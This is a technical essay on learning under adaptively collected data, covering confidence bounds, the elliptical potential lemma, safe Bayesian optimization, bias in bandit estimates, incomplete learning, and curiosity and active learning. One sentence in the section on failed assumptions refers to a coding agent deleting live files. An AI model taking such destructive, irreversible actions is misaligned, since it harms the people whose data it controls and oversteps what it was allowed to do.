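Adaptive sampling can make estimation harder for any method. Khamaru and colleagues prove that at least one way of choosing actions makes every estimator's expected squared error, relative to w(x)², at least proportional to d·log T. That ratio stays bounded when the actions are fixed in advance.

Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (2023) shows how such a sampling rule can keep the data from revealing the true coefficients. In the simplest case there are two features, and either both coefficients are zero or the first is 1 and the second is unknown. The rule fixes the second feature at 1 and continually adjusts the first so that the second hypothesis, with its best guess of the unknown coefficient, also predicts a reward of zero. In a continuous-time version, the data never provide evidence for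 one hypothesis over the other.

Lattimore also simulated this rule in discrete time, with both true coefficients equal to zero. After 100,000 observations, the estimates of the first coefficient clustered around 1. His formula implies a standard error of roughly 0.3, so an ordinary 95 percent interval around 1 would stop at about 0.4 and miss the true value. The coefficient was fixed in advance, so this failure comes entirely from how the rule collected the data.

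Letting the learner pick its own actions can widen the bounds much more for kernel models, which extend linear models to flexible curves. For these models, the maximal information gain replaces the bound on log det V. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that, in discrete time, the multiplier must grow with the square root of this gain for some kernels. In one of their examples, collecting 16 times as much data doubles the multiplier, whereas under suitable conditions the multiplier for inputs fixed in advance grows only logarithmically. They leave open whether square-root growth is also necessary for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which are common in practice.

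These are worst cases, and UCB doesn't choose actions to make its own estimates inaccurate. Lattimore suspects that a more specific analysis could give better guarantees when the available actions stay the same. A learner can also use narrower intervals if it collects data in batches and doesn't adjust its choices to results within a batch. But he notes that methods that introduce independence this way generally perform worse in practice.

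### The elliptical potential lemma

Wider intervals don't stop the learner from becoming certain about the actions it takes. The elliptical potential lemma limits the total uncertainty of the chosen actions. With features of length at most 1 and the regularization above,

Σ w(xₜ)² ≤ 2 log det V ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/d)

where w(xₜ) is the uncertainty just before the learner takes action xₜ. The lemma holds for any sequence of actions, including one that someone has picked to keep the learner as uncertain as possible.

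Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári give a short proof of the lemma in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). Each action multiplies the determinant of *V* by 1 + w(xₜ)², so more uncertain actions increase it more. The feature lengths limit how large the determinant can become. Because w² is at most 2 log(1 + w²) when *w* is at most 1, summing over all rounds gives the lemma.

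With a single feature always equal to 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 9.8 over 10,000 rounds. With ten features, the total is at most about 138, or 0.014 per round. The noise variance is 1, so uncertainty about θ adds at most about 1.4 percent to the variance of a reward on average. At most 276 of the 10,000 rounds can have a squared uncertainty of 0.5 or more.

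The regret in each round is at most twice the margin, so the lemma and the self-normalized bound together give a limit on regret. The table uses d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ‖θ‖ = 1.

| Rounds | Largest multiplier | Limit on total squared uncertainty | Limit per round | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 48 | 0.48 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 138 | 0.014 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.0 | 230 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |

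Average rewards here lie between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2 per round. At 10,000 rounds, the regret guarantee is no tighter than this limit, even though the lemma already shows that average uncertainty is small.

The lemma also remains useful when the initial beliefs are vague. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives a version in which the variance of those beliefs appears inside the logarithm. If that variance is 100 times the noise variance, the limit for ten features and 10,000 rounds rises from 138 to about 230, provided each round's contribution is capped at 1. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma for General Distributions* (2021) extends the result to beliefs and noise that aren't normally distributed, and applies it to Thompson sampling.

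An agent with outcome feedback and a correct model class therefore can't remain uncertain about actions it keeps choosing. Even if it always chooses the most uncertain action, it eventually runs out of very uncertain ones. The lemma doesn't limit uncertainty about actions the agent avoids, as with the cautious controller that stops acting and so stops learning.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

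**The model is wrong.** The lemma limits the uncertainty the model calculates, which may differ from its actual error. Suppose the agent assumes that the time a script saves is proportional to folder size, but the script actually saves 1 minute on a folder of size 0.5 and nothing on a folder of size 1. If the agent runs it equally often on both, least squares estimates 0.4 minutes per unit of size and predicts savings of 0.2 and 0.4 minutes. After a million runs, both predictions are still wrong and rank the folders in the wrong order, even though the calculated uncertainty approaches zero.

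A small misfit in the model can also cause a larger error in its estimates. If the best linear model with d features is off by up to ε for each action, a least-squares fit to adaptively collected data can be off by about √d·ε for some action. Du and colleagues, and Lattimore and colleagues, proved lower bounds of this kind in 2020. With 10,000 features, the error could be 100 times the original misfit, and even unlimited data might not remove it.

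The matrix *V* gives old observations the same weight as new ones, even when the world has changed. Suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, and its coefficient drifts at random, adding 0.01 to its variance each round. The squared uncertainty then settles at about 0.105 instead of approaching zero. Over 10,000 rounds it adds up to about 1,050, compared with the lemma's limit of 18 for a fixed coefficient. Such changes add regret that no algorithm can fully avoid. *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits* (2024) proves lower bounds on regret, for any algorithm, when the reward function can change by a limited total amount.

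An action adds information only if the agent sees its result. If the agent sees one result in every hundred, the total for the single constant feature rises from 9.8 to about 520. If it never sees a result, its uncertainty never falls. Selective feedback can be worse than rare or missing feedback. For example, if a script destroys its log when it crashes, only its successes are recorded, so the agent becomes confident in an estimate that is too high.

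**One surprise can do irreversible harm.** The lemma limits a sum over many rounds, but a single round may be enough for a disaster. A regret bound would treat an accident like the coding agent's deletion of live files as one bad round, after which the agent could carry on as before.

### SafeOpt and its assumed constants

Safe Bayesian optimization is meant to prevent such surprises during learning. Sui and colleagues introduced its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. It searches for the best setting of a machine or treatment without ever testing one whose performance falls below a safety threshold. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses of SafeOpt and related methods on quadrotors, walking robots and other systems.

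*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how SafeOpt works. The user supplies a few settings known to be safe. A Gaussian process, a kernel model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, then provides lower and upper bounds on performance. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply performance can change. If the safety threshold is 0, the lower bound at one setting is 0.6 and performance changes by at most 2 per unit, then every setting within 0.3 units of that one is safe.

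Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings that might help enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest interval and updates the model. Like UCB, it picks uncertain actions, but only where it can rule out a dangerous result. If its constants are correct, it avoids unsafe settings with high probability and approaches the best setting it can reach safely. It may never find a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

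The guarantee depends on how much SafeOpt multiplies the model's uncertainty, and this multiplier depends on the norm of the unknown performance function. The norm measures how large and irregular a function is, relative to the kernel. Suppose the model estimates that a new setting is 0.5 above the threshold, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With a multiplier of 3, the lower bound is 0.2 above the threshold, so SafeOpt may try the setting. With a multiplier of 7, the lower bound is 0.2 below the threshold, so SafeOpt is not allowed to try it. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that SafeOpt may try unsafe settings if the assumed norm is too small, and may stop exploring if it is too large.

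Observations alone can't determine the right norm bound. Performance may be high at two neighbouring settings and drop sharply between them, and only an assumption about the function rules that out. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently can't derive a norm bound from the knowledge they usually have. It concludes that nobody can ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as the algorithms rely on such a bound.

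Many users avoid the problem by setting the multiplier by hand. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used heuristic intervals, which voids the theoretical guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the same criticism of fixed multipliers. These heuristics can still produce cautious behaviour, but the 2026 review also cites safety violations caused by badly chosen model parameters.

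Fiedler and colleagues propose two fixes. One calculates the multiplier from a valid bound but still needs the norm. The other, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), instead bases safety on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on the function's slope. This limit is easier to interpret than a norm, though *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that finding a valid one isn't trivial either.

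PACSBO and its successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), estimate the unknown function's norm from data and deliberately overestimate it. In the successor's toy example, its algorithm explored safely, while SafeOpt either explored too little or tried unsafe settings, depending on the assumed norm. The new method has statistical guarantees, but it still assumes the unknown function belongs to the family the kernel describes.

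More general learning agents face the same limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a safe starting point and a known norm bound on the error of its initial model of the world. It notes that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown dynamics.

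## Why learners stay wrong about actions they stop taking

The elliptical potential lemma doesn't cover actions that a learner has given up. If a few unlucky results make a good action look bad, the learner may never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

### An exact example

A learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Arm A always pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average, but the learner doesn't know its success rate. The learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In each round it picks the arm with the higher expected payoff, or B if they tie.

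After *S* successes and *F* failures on B, the learner's estimate of B is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), which is at least 0.5 exactly when S ≥ F. The learner therefore plays B until failures first outnumber successes. It then switches to A permanently, because A's payoffs carry no information about B.

The difference S − F is a random walk that starts at zero, rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. Let *h* be the probability that the walk ever drops one below its current level. It may do so at once, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it rises by one and then has to drop by one twice, which has probability h². So

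h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The walk tends upwards, so it has some chance of never dropping below its starting point, which rules out 1. The learner therefore abandons the better arm forever with probability 2/3.

Sixty percent of the learners who give up on B do so after a single failure, with an estimate of 1/3. On average, those who give up play B five times, and their final estimate is always below 0.5. The remaining third of learners keep playing B, and their estimates approach 0.6.

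After one failure, the learner still assigns a 25 percent probability to B being better than A, so it isn't overconfident, but its decision rule doesn't account for this uncertainty. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule would eventually try B again.

### The negative bias of adaptively collected data

If many such learners each reported the share of successes they had seen on B, their reports would average about 0.31 in the long run, roughly half the true rate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that the expected sample average of every action is at or below its true mean under any rule with two properties. First, a higher average for an action never makes the rule less likely to pick it. Second, the results of an action that the rule passes over don't affect the rule's choice among the others. The expected average equals the true mean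 only if an action's results don't affect how often the learner tries it.

Three trials are enough to produce the bias. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. A learner tries each once, then gives the third trial to whichever did better, or to the first action if they tie. If the first action fails and the second succeeds, the first keeps an average of 0. In every other case the first gets another trial, which tends to move its average towards 0.5. The first action's expected average is therefore 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

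Nie and colleagues also simulated a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest average so far. With two actions whose true means were 1 and 0.75, the bias was −0.29 after 8 rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000. A UCB rule had a similar bias in short runs, but its estimate for the best action soon recovered because it kept trying that action.

The researchers tested several corrections. Data splitting takes two samples at each choice, using one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves only half the data for estimation, so in short runs the mean squared error was 1 to 35 percent higher than with no correction. Their own method adds random noise to the choices, then calculates which true means best explain both the results and the choices. It removed at least 82 percent of the bias and usually reduced the squared error too. Part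 of that improvement probably comes from the noise itself, which makes the learner explore a lot. At the level they used, a learner that knew both means would still pick the worse action about 44 percent of the time. Neither method can correct data collected without it.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

The bias depends on averaging over learners. If someone pooled all the learners' plays of B at a fixed time, so that a learner with a thousand plays counted a thousand times as much as a learner with one, the expected number of successes would be exactly 0.6 times the expected number of plays. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this fact to derive a formula for the bias of an action's average:

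bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / E[number of trials]

If a good average leads to more trials, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

Stopping can instead bias an average upwards. If a developer tests a script that works half the time and stops at the first success, the expected share of successes is 0.69, because the test always ends on a good result. Choosing which action to report also adds upward bias, since the action that looks best was often partly lucky. Shin and colleagues prove that one common UCB algorithm for finding the best action, in which all three effects operate, reports too high an average for the action it chooses. The same data can therefore underestimate each action on average and still overestimate the chosen one.

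In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated the size of the bias for UCB rules that run for a fixed number of rounds. The bias matters most when several actions tie for best, because small fluctuations then decide which of them the learner picks. With three tied actions, 1,000 rounds and rewards with a standard deviation of about 1, each average is too low by about 0.18 standard errors. A one-sided test with an intended 5 percent error rate would then wrongly place the true mean below its actual value 6.8 percent of the time, and still 6.6 percent of the time after 10,000 rounds. An ordinary two-sided 95 percent interval has almost the right coverage, because it misses more often on one side and less often on the other.

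Exploration makes these distortions mild compared with the greedy learner's. In the paper's formulas, a UCB rule that explores enough to halve its bias, measured in standard errors, has about four times the regret.

### Inverse-probability weighting

A learner that chooses at random can correct the bias by giving more weight to results from actions it was unlikely to take. Let eₜ be the probability with which it picked B in round *t*, given everything it had seen. Inverse-probability weighting estimates B's mean as

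(1/T) Σ 1{B picked in round t} · Yₜ / eₜ

where Yₜ is the reward. If the learner had a 10 percent chance of picking B, a result from B counts ten times. In each round the chance eₜ of seeing B cancels the weight 1/eₜ, so the expected contribution is B's true mean, however the learner arrived at eₜ. The weight is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an action is under a new policy than under the policy that produced the data. The new policy here is one that always picks B.

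The method requires eₜ to be positive and known in every round. Once the greedy learner stops choosing B, its eₜ is zero, and weighting can't replace data it never collects. UCB has the same problem because it chooses its action deterministically, so eₜ is either 0 or 1 in each round.

The weighted estimate is noisy when the learner has a small probability of picking an action. If the learner picks B with a fixed probability of 5 percent for 1,000 rounds, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary average of the roughly 50 results from B. In short simulations by Nie and colleagues, weighting increased the mean squared error by a factor of 2.4 to 4.

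The noise also varies from run to run. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that splits its first half evenly between two arms and then gives the arm that looks better 90 percent of the second half. An arm's weighted estimate is precise if the arm starts well and erratic if it starts badly. Across runs, the estimates aren't normally distributed, so ordinary confidence intervals fail even though the bias is gone. The paper's solution gives less influence to rounds in which the arm had a small probability of being chosen. This restores valid intervals in long experiments under certain conditions, but it can't help with an arm that the learner tries only a limited number of times.

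### Closed-loop identification

Control theorists found a more general version of the problem. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a controller that has a finite list of candidate models of a system. At each step it finds the model that best fits the data so far and takes the action that this model prescribes. They showed that the controller settles on a model that correctly predicts the system's behaviour under the controller's own policy. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, write this result as

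p(s′ | s, π(s)) = p\*(s′ | s, π(s))

where *p* is the final model, *p*\* is the true system and π is the final policy. The equation holds for every situation *s*, but only for the action π(s) that the controller takes there. This is closed-loop identification, and the final model can be wrong about every other action.

A wrong model can still give the right action. Take a system with state x and action u, in which the next state is ax + bu plus noise. The true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, but the controller believes a = 2 and b = 1. To bring the state to zero, it chooses u = −2x, which is also the best action in the true system. Its predictions are correct as long as it keeps doing this. But it believes that the state would double if it did nothing, when in fact the state would stay the same.

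In other cases the error reduces the controller's reward. The controller receives exactly the reward its model predicts for its policy, and the model predicts no higher reward for any other policy. If a better policy exists, the model must underestimate the highest possible reward. The controller would discover an overestimate by trying for the extra reward and failing to get it, but an underestimate gives it no reason to try the better policy, so the error is never tested. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a bias of maximum likelihood towards models with lower optimal rewards.

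As a remedy, Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 that the learner add a bonus for models in which it could earn more reward. The bonus has to shrink over time so that the data eventually outweigh it, but slowly enough to overcome the bias. Mete and colleagues applied this idea to DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains a world model on its own experience and improves its policy inside that model. On a set of Atari games, the change raised the average score from 97 to 153 percent of human performance. This fits their diagnosis that such systems explore too little, but better scores don't show that the world model became more accurate about actions the agent avoids.

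### Incomplete learning in pricing

Economists call a related failure incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, give an example in which the response to an action *x* is θx plus noise, and the true value of θ is 2.5. The learner estimates θ by least squares and sets *x* to that estimate minus 1. If the estimate is close to 1, *x* is close to 0, and the response contains almost no information about θ. In 20 percent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 rounds. This resembles the turn-off effect in cautious control, except that this learner makes no allowance for uncertainty.

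Changes in the world don't necessarily help. When θ moved up and down within a fixed range, 20 percent of runs still got stuck. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the learner can escape if θ moves away from the uninformative value fast enough, or if the learner bases its estimates on a suitably chosen window of recent data.

A seller can get stuck in the same way. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example with two possible demand curves. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both probabilities are 50 percent at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which curve is correct. A seller who maximizes immediate expected profit charges exactly 1 when it gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, so its belief and its price then stay the same.

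In this example the seller's belief can approach 2/3 from below but never cross it. If the second curve is correct, a seller who starts at 50 percent always ends up at 2/3. If the first is correct, the belief ends at either 0 or 2/3. Averaged over both cases, a Bayesian's expected future belief must equal its present one, so

0.5 = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 × P

where *P* is the chance of getting stuck when the first curve is correct. This gives P = 1/2, so the seller gets stuck in three quarters of cases overall. It then loses 6 or 8 percent of the best possible profit on every customer, depending on the curve. If the seller instead tries a very different price whenever its belief comes near 2/3, the total loss over 2,000 customers can be as low as the profit from about four.

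Planning ahead doesn't always prevent incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied sellers who consider the future value of information but discount later profits. As Harrison and colleagues recount, he showed that even the optimal policy may never find the best price.

In the two-armed example, the learner stays wrong about B when it expects to lose more by trying B again than it would gain from what it learned. Suppose it values each round at 90 percent of the one before. After two failures in a row, it estimates B's success rate at 0.25, and it expects to lose 0.25 in payoff by trying B again. Even if that try revealed B's exact success rate, the expected future gain would be only 0.14. An optimal learner therefore gives up on B after those two failures, if not sooner, so it abandons the better arm at least 16 percent of the time.

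### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call the stable outcome of this process a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. For example, a shop might never cut its prices because it expects a rival to start a price war. If the rival would do nothing, the shop is mistaken, but its own experience never contradicts it. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do.

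The stuck seller is a one-player version. It forecasts a 50 percent chance of a sale at its price of 1, which is correct under either demand curve. At a price of 1.33, it would forecast 33 percent, but the true chance is either 20 or 40 percent, depending on the curve.

### Drift and calibration after giving up

This mechanism pushes learners towards predictable actions. A learner that abandons arm B after one failure has an error of 0 on arm A and 0.27 on B. Picking between them at random would give an average error of 0.13, so the learner's drift is −0.13. The effect depends on outcome feedback, because a learner corrects an overestimate by trying the action and seeing the result. Without feedback, overestimates last as long as underestimates, and the learner keeps choosing the actions it overrates.

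A learner's calibration on the actions it chooses doesn't show whether it is calibrated on the alternatives. Learners who gave up on B predict an average payoff of 0.5 from the arm they play and receive it, while learners who stayed with B come to predict 0.6 and receive that. Both groups end up perfectly calibrated on the arm they play, so this check can't distinguish the third of learners who found the better arm from the two thirds who abandoned it. Forcing a learner to play B a hundred times would usually be enough to show which group it belongs to.

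## Active learning and curiosity: choosing inputs because they are uncertain

A learner that only pursues reward often ends up choosing actions whose outcomes it can predict. In active learning and curiosity-driven exploration, the learner instead seeks out inputs whose outcomes it can't yet predict, because those should improve its model the most.

Active learning is a way to train a model when unlabelled data is plentiful but labels are expensive, as in medical imaging. The learner starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a model on the labelled set, and an acquisition function then scores every example in the pool. A person labels the examples with the highest scores, the learner retrains the model with the new labels included, and the cycle repeats. An acquisition function usually has no reward term, unlike a UCB rule, which adds an uncertainty bonus to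 an estimated reward.

### Predictive entropy and expected information gain

The simplest score is predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. It adds epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together.

Expected information gain isolates the epistemic part. Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed it as an acquisition function in 2011, under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It equals

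H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where both averages run over all the parameter values the learner still considers plausible. The second term is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the true parameters.

Suppose a learner knows that one coin is fair, and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely for another. It gives heads a 50 percent chance on the next flip of either coin.

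| Coin | Predictive entropy | Entropy left if the bias were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown bias, no flips yet | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| The same coin after 10 heads and 10 tails | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

Predictive entropy ranks all three equally, so a learner relying on it could keep flipping the fair coin forever. BALD picks the coin the learner hasn't flipped yet, and that coin's score falls as the results come in.

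Information gain also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the bias itself, which is a convenient form for choosing actions. *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (Sharafeldin, Imam and Choi, 2023) uses this form for an agent that sees only a small patch of a hidden image at a time. The agent looks next wherever it expects the new patch to reduce its uncertainty most.

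Nobody can average exactly over all plausible parameters of a neural network. One approximation is an ensemble of separately trained networks. Another is dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of one network switched off. The estimated gain is 0.53 bits if half the versions give an outcome a 90 percent chance and half give it 10 percent, but zero if they all give it 50 percent. Charpentier and colleagues point out that the spread of dropout predictions provably doesn't shrink to zero with more data, and that nothing guarantees a finite ensemble will disagree about inputs far from its training data.

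### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In reinforcement learning, an agent may have to take hundreds of correct steps before it receives any reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the agent should also reward itself for reaching situations its world model predicts badly. A common version of this curiosity reward is the squared prediction error

‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a summary of what the agent observes next and f(s, a) is the world model's prediction of it. As the model improves, the reward for familiar situations falls and the agent moves on.

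This works surprisingly well in video games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. In about three quarters of the games, these agents scored more points than an agent that moved at random. They also learned to avoid dying, because death returns the player to the start of the game, which their model already predicts well.

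But prediction error includes aleatoric noise. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, an agent with a perfect model of a fair coin still earns an average of 1 bit per flip, and this average never declines. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing random pictures and never leaves. The elliptical potential lemma does not rule this out, because it bounds only the epistemic part of the error.

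Burda and colleagues hadn't seen the problem in their games, so they built an environment to test it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward only for reaching the room farthest away. An agent with curiosity usually learned to reach the goal every time, while one without it never found the goal. They then added a television to the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

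One of the two curiosity rewards in this experiment was supposed to resist noise. It compared only features that help to work out which action the agent had just taken, so it should ignore things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. This filter probably fails with the remote control, because a sudden change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button.

### Rewarding disagreement or progress

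One fix is to reward disagreement within an ensemble of world models. If an outcome is pure noise, all the models eventually predict the same average, so their disagreement disappears even though none of them can predict individual outcomes. Scholz, Bertram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning* with a simulated vehicle in a world with obstacles, force fields and patches of fog that corrupted its position readings. An agent that sought high predicted uncertainty was drawn to the fog, while agents that sought disagreement between models concentrated on what they could learn.

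Another fix is to reward learning progress, the reduction in prediction error. Schmidhuber proposed a version of this in 1991 too, comparing the model's error on an observation just before and just after training on it. The difference should average roughly zero for noise, but a single comparison is unreliable.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how much this matters using an agent that moved around a grid of 900 cells, each displaying a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always showed the same picture, while the pixels in the other half were random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

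| What the agent received as a reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that gave every pixel a 50 percent chance of being white would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that pursued prediction error ended up with a model no better than guessing. It had spent almost all its time among the random pictures. The agent that pursued one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than an agent that moved at random.

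The best practical method in the experiment trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain at each cell after an update. The agent's reward is the current error minus this prediction. If the critic underestimates the noise at a cell, the agent keeps returning there, and each visit helps correct the critic. An overestimate is harder to correct because it makes the agent avoid the cell, as a greedy learner avoids an action it underrates. The critic shares what it learns across cells, which should help correct overestimates.

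The grid also shows why it matters how we measure drift. Suppose the agent that pursues prediction error stands on the border between the halves, and its model gives every pixel on both sides a 50 percent chance. That prediction is exactly right for the random half, so its error against the true probabilities is 0 there and 7.07 on the learnable side. If the agent steps into the noise because it can't predict the pixels there, it avoids the side its model is wrong about, and its drift is about −3.5.

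Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of their comparison. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested both repairs on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra action that froze the car and returned random observations. They counted how many of 100 regions of the state space each agent visited. The agent whose curiosity was based on prediction error visited 91 percent of the regions without the noisy action but only 13 percent with it. Coverage fell from 91 to 61 percent with ensemble disagreement, and from 77 to 67 percent with the researchers' own measure of learning progress.

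Learning progress therefore lost the least, but ensembles explored more when there was no noise. With noise, the gap between the two repairs was smaller than the standard deviation across the learning-progress agent's five runs, which was 15 points. Ensembles also need more compute, since they require several models.

Noise can still attract a learner that seeks disagreement within an ensemble for a while, because the members need data to agree on the noise's average. If each member estimates the mean of pure noise with variance 1 from 100 separate observations, their estimates have a variance of 0.01. This uncertainty is epistemic, but knowing the average of a random picture is of little use. Information gain has the same limitation, since it measures how much the learner would learn, not whether the knowledge is useful.

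*Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one way to apply these ideas to robots. The method compares the current model's loss with that of a slowly updated copy, so the agent prefers situations in which its model is improving.

### Examples the model can't learn

Burda and colleagues note that unpredictability caused by a limited model or missing information can trap a curious agent, just as randomness can. In active learning, this happens when the pool contains questions that have definite answers but are beyond the model's abilities.

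Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active-learning methods, including predictive entropy and BALD, on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Across five models and four datasets, no method consistently did better than labelling randomly chosen examples, though active learning had worked well on simpler tasks such as sorting articles by topic.

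To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25 to 30 percent of examples, confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required the model to read text in the image, such as the first word on a car, or to know facts that weren't in the picture. Others were ambiguous, such as asking what is on a shelf that holds several objects. The active-learning methods picked large numbers of these examples early on and turned to easier ones only as the supply ran down.

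When the researchers removed the hardest half of the pool, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller when they removed 25 percent of the pool, and smaller still at 10 percent. So the hard examples caused much of the problem, but removing them this way isn't a practical remedy, because identifying them required labels for the entire pool.

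BALD should in principle avoid examples that teach the model nothing, but this guarantee assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. If no version of a network can read text, the versions may keep disagreeing about the word on the car no matter how many such examples they are trained on.

The result of a later test was similar but less clear-cut. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. No method consistently beat random choice when the pool was drawn from three datasets. On one of the datasets, BALD reached 65.9 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for random choice. After the researchers removed the hardest quarter of the pool, BALD reached 68.4 percent and random choice 67.7. These differences are about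 as large as the variation between runs, but the uncertainty-based methods improved across the datasets.

Some hard examples were useful, however, so a learner that simply avoided difficulty would miss some valuable data. Models trained on medium and hard examples did better on the hardest dataset than models trained on easy and medium ones (39.1 against 36.9 percent), but much worse on the easiest dataset (76.3 against 86.0 percent). Training on only the hardest examples, including those the model couldn't learn, left accuracy on the easiest dataset at 34 percent, roughly what guessing among three answers would achieve.

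Uncertainty sampling remains useful when the pool of unlabeled data suits the model. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) supports its use on tabular data.

### A training set that misrepresents the population

Even when every chosen example is learnable, the training set no longer resembles the population, which can cause errors if the model cannot represent the true relationship. Suppose that relationship is y = x², inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner can only fit a straight line. A linear model is most uncertain at the ends of the range, so the learner requests labels at 0 and 1 and fits y = x. This line fits both labelled points exactly, but its mean squared error on the population is 0.033. The best line for the population, y = x − 1/6, has an error of 0.006. A model that could represent the curve could learn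 it from any sufficiently varied set of inputs.

Selection also distorts the estimate of a model's average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90 of the 100 examples in a pool and 1 on the other 10, so its average loss is 0.19. If half the learner's picks come from the 10 hard examples, the average loss on its picks is 0.55.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for this by giving each labelled example a weight. If the learner labels *M* examples from a pool of *N*, the weight of the *m*-th one is

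vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1)

where qₘ is the probability with which the learner picked that example from those still unlabelled. With a single label this reduces to 1/(N·q₁), the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects bandit data. In the example above, each hard example has a 1 in 20 chance of being the first pick and gets a weight of 0.2, while each easy one has a 1 in 180 chance and gets 1.8. The expected weighted loss is ½ × 0.2 × 1 + ½ × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is correct. The rest of the formula accounts for the fact that the learner never labels the same example twice. If the learner picks at random or labels the whole pool, all the weights equal 1.

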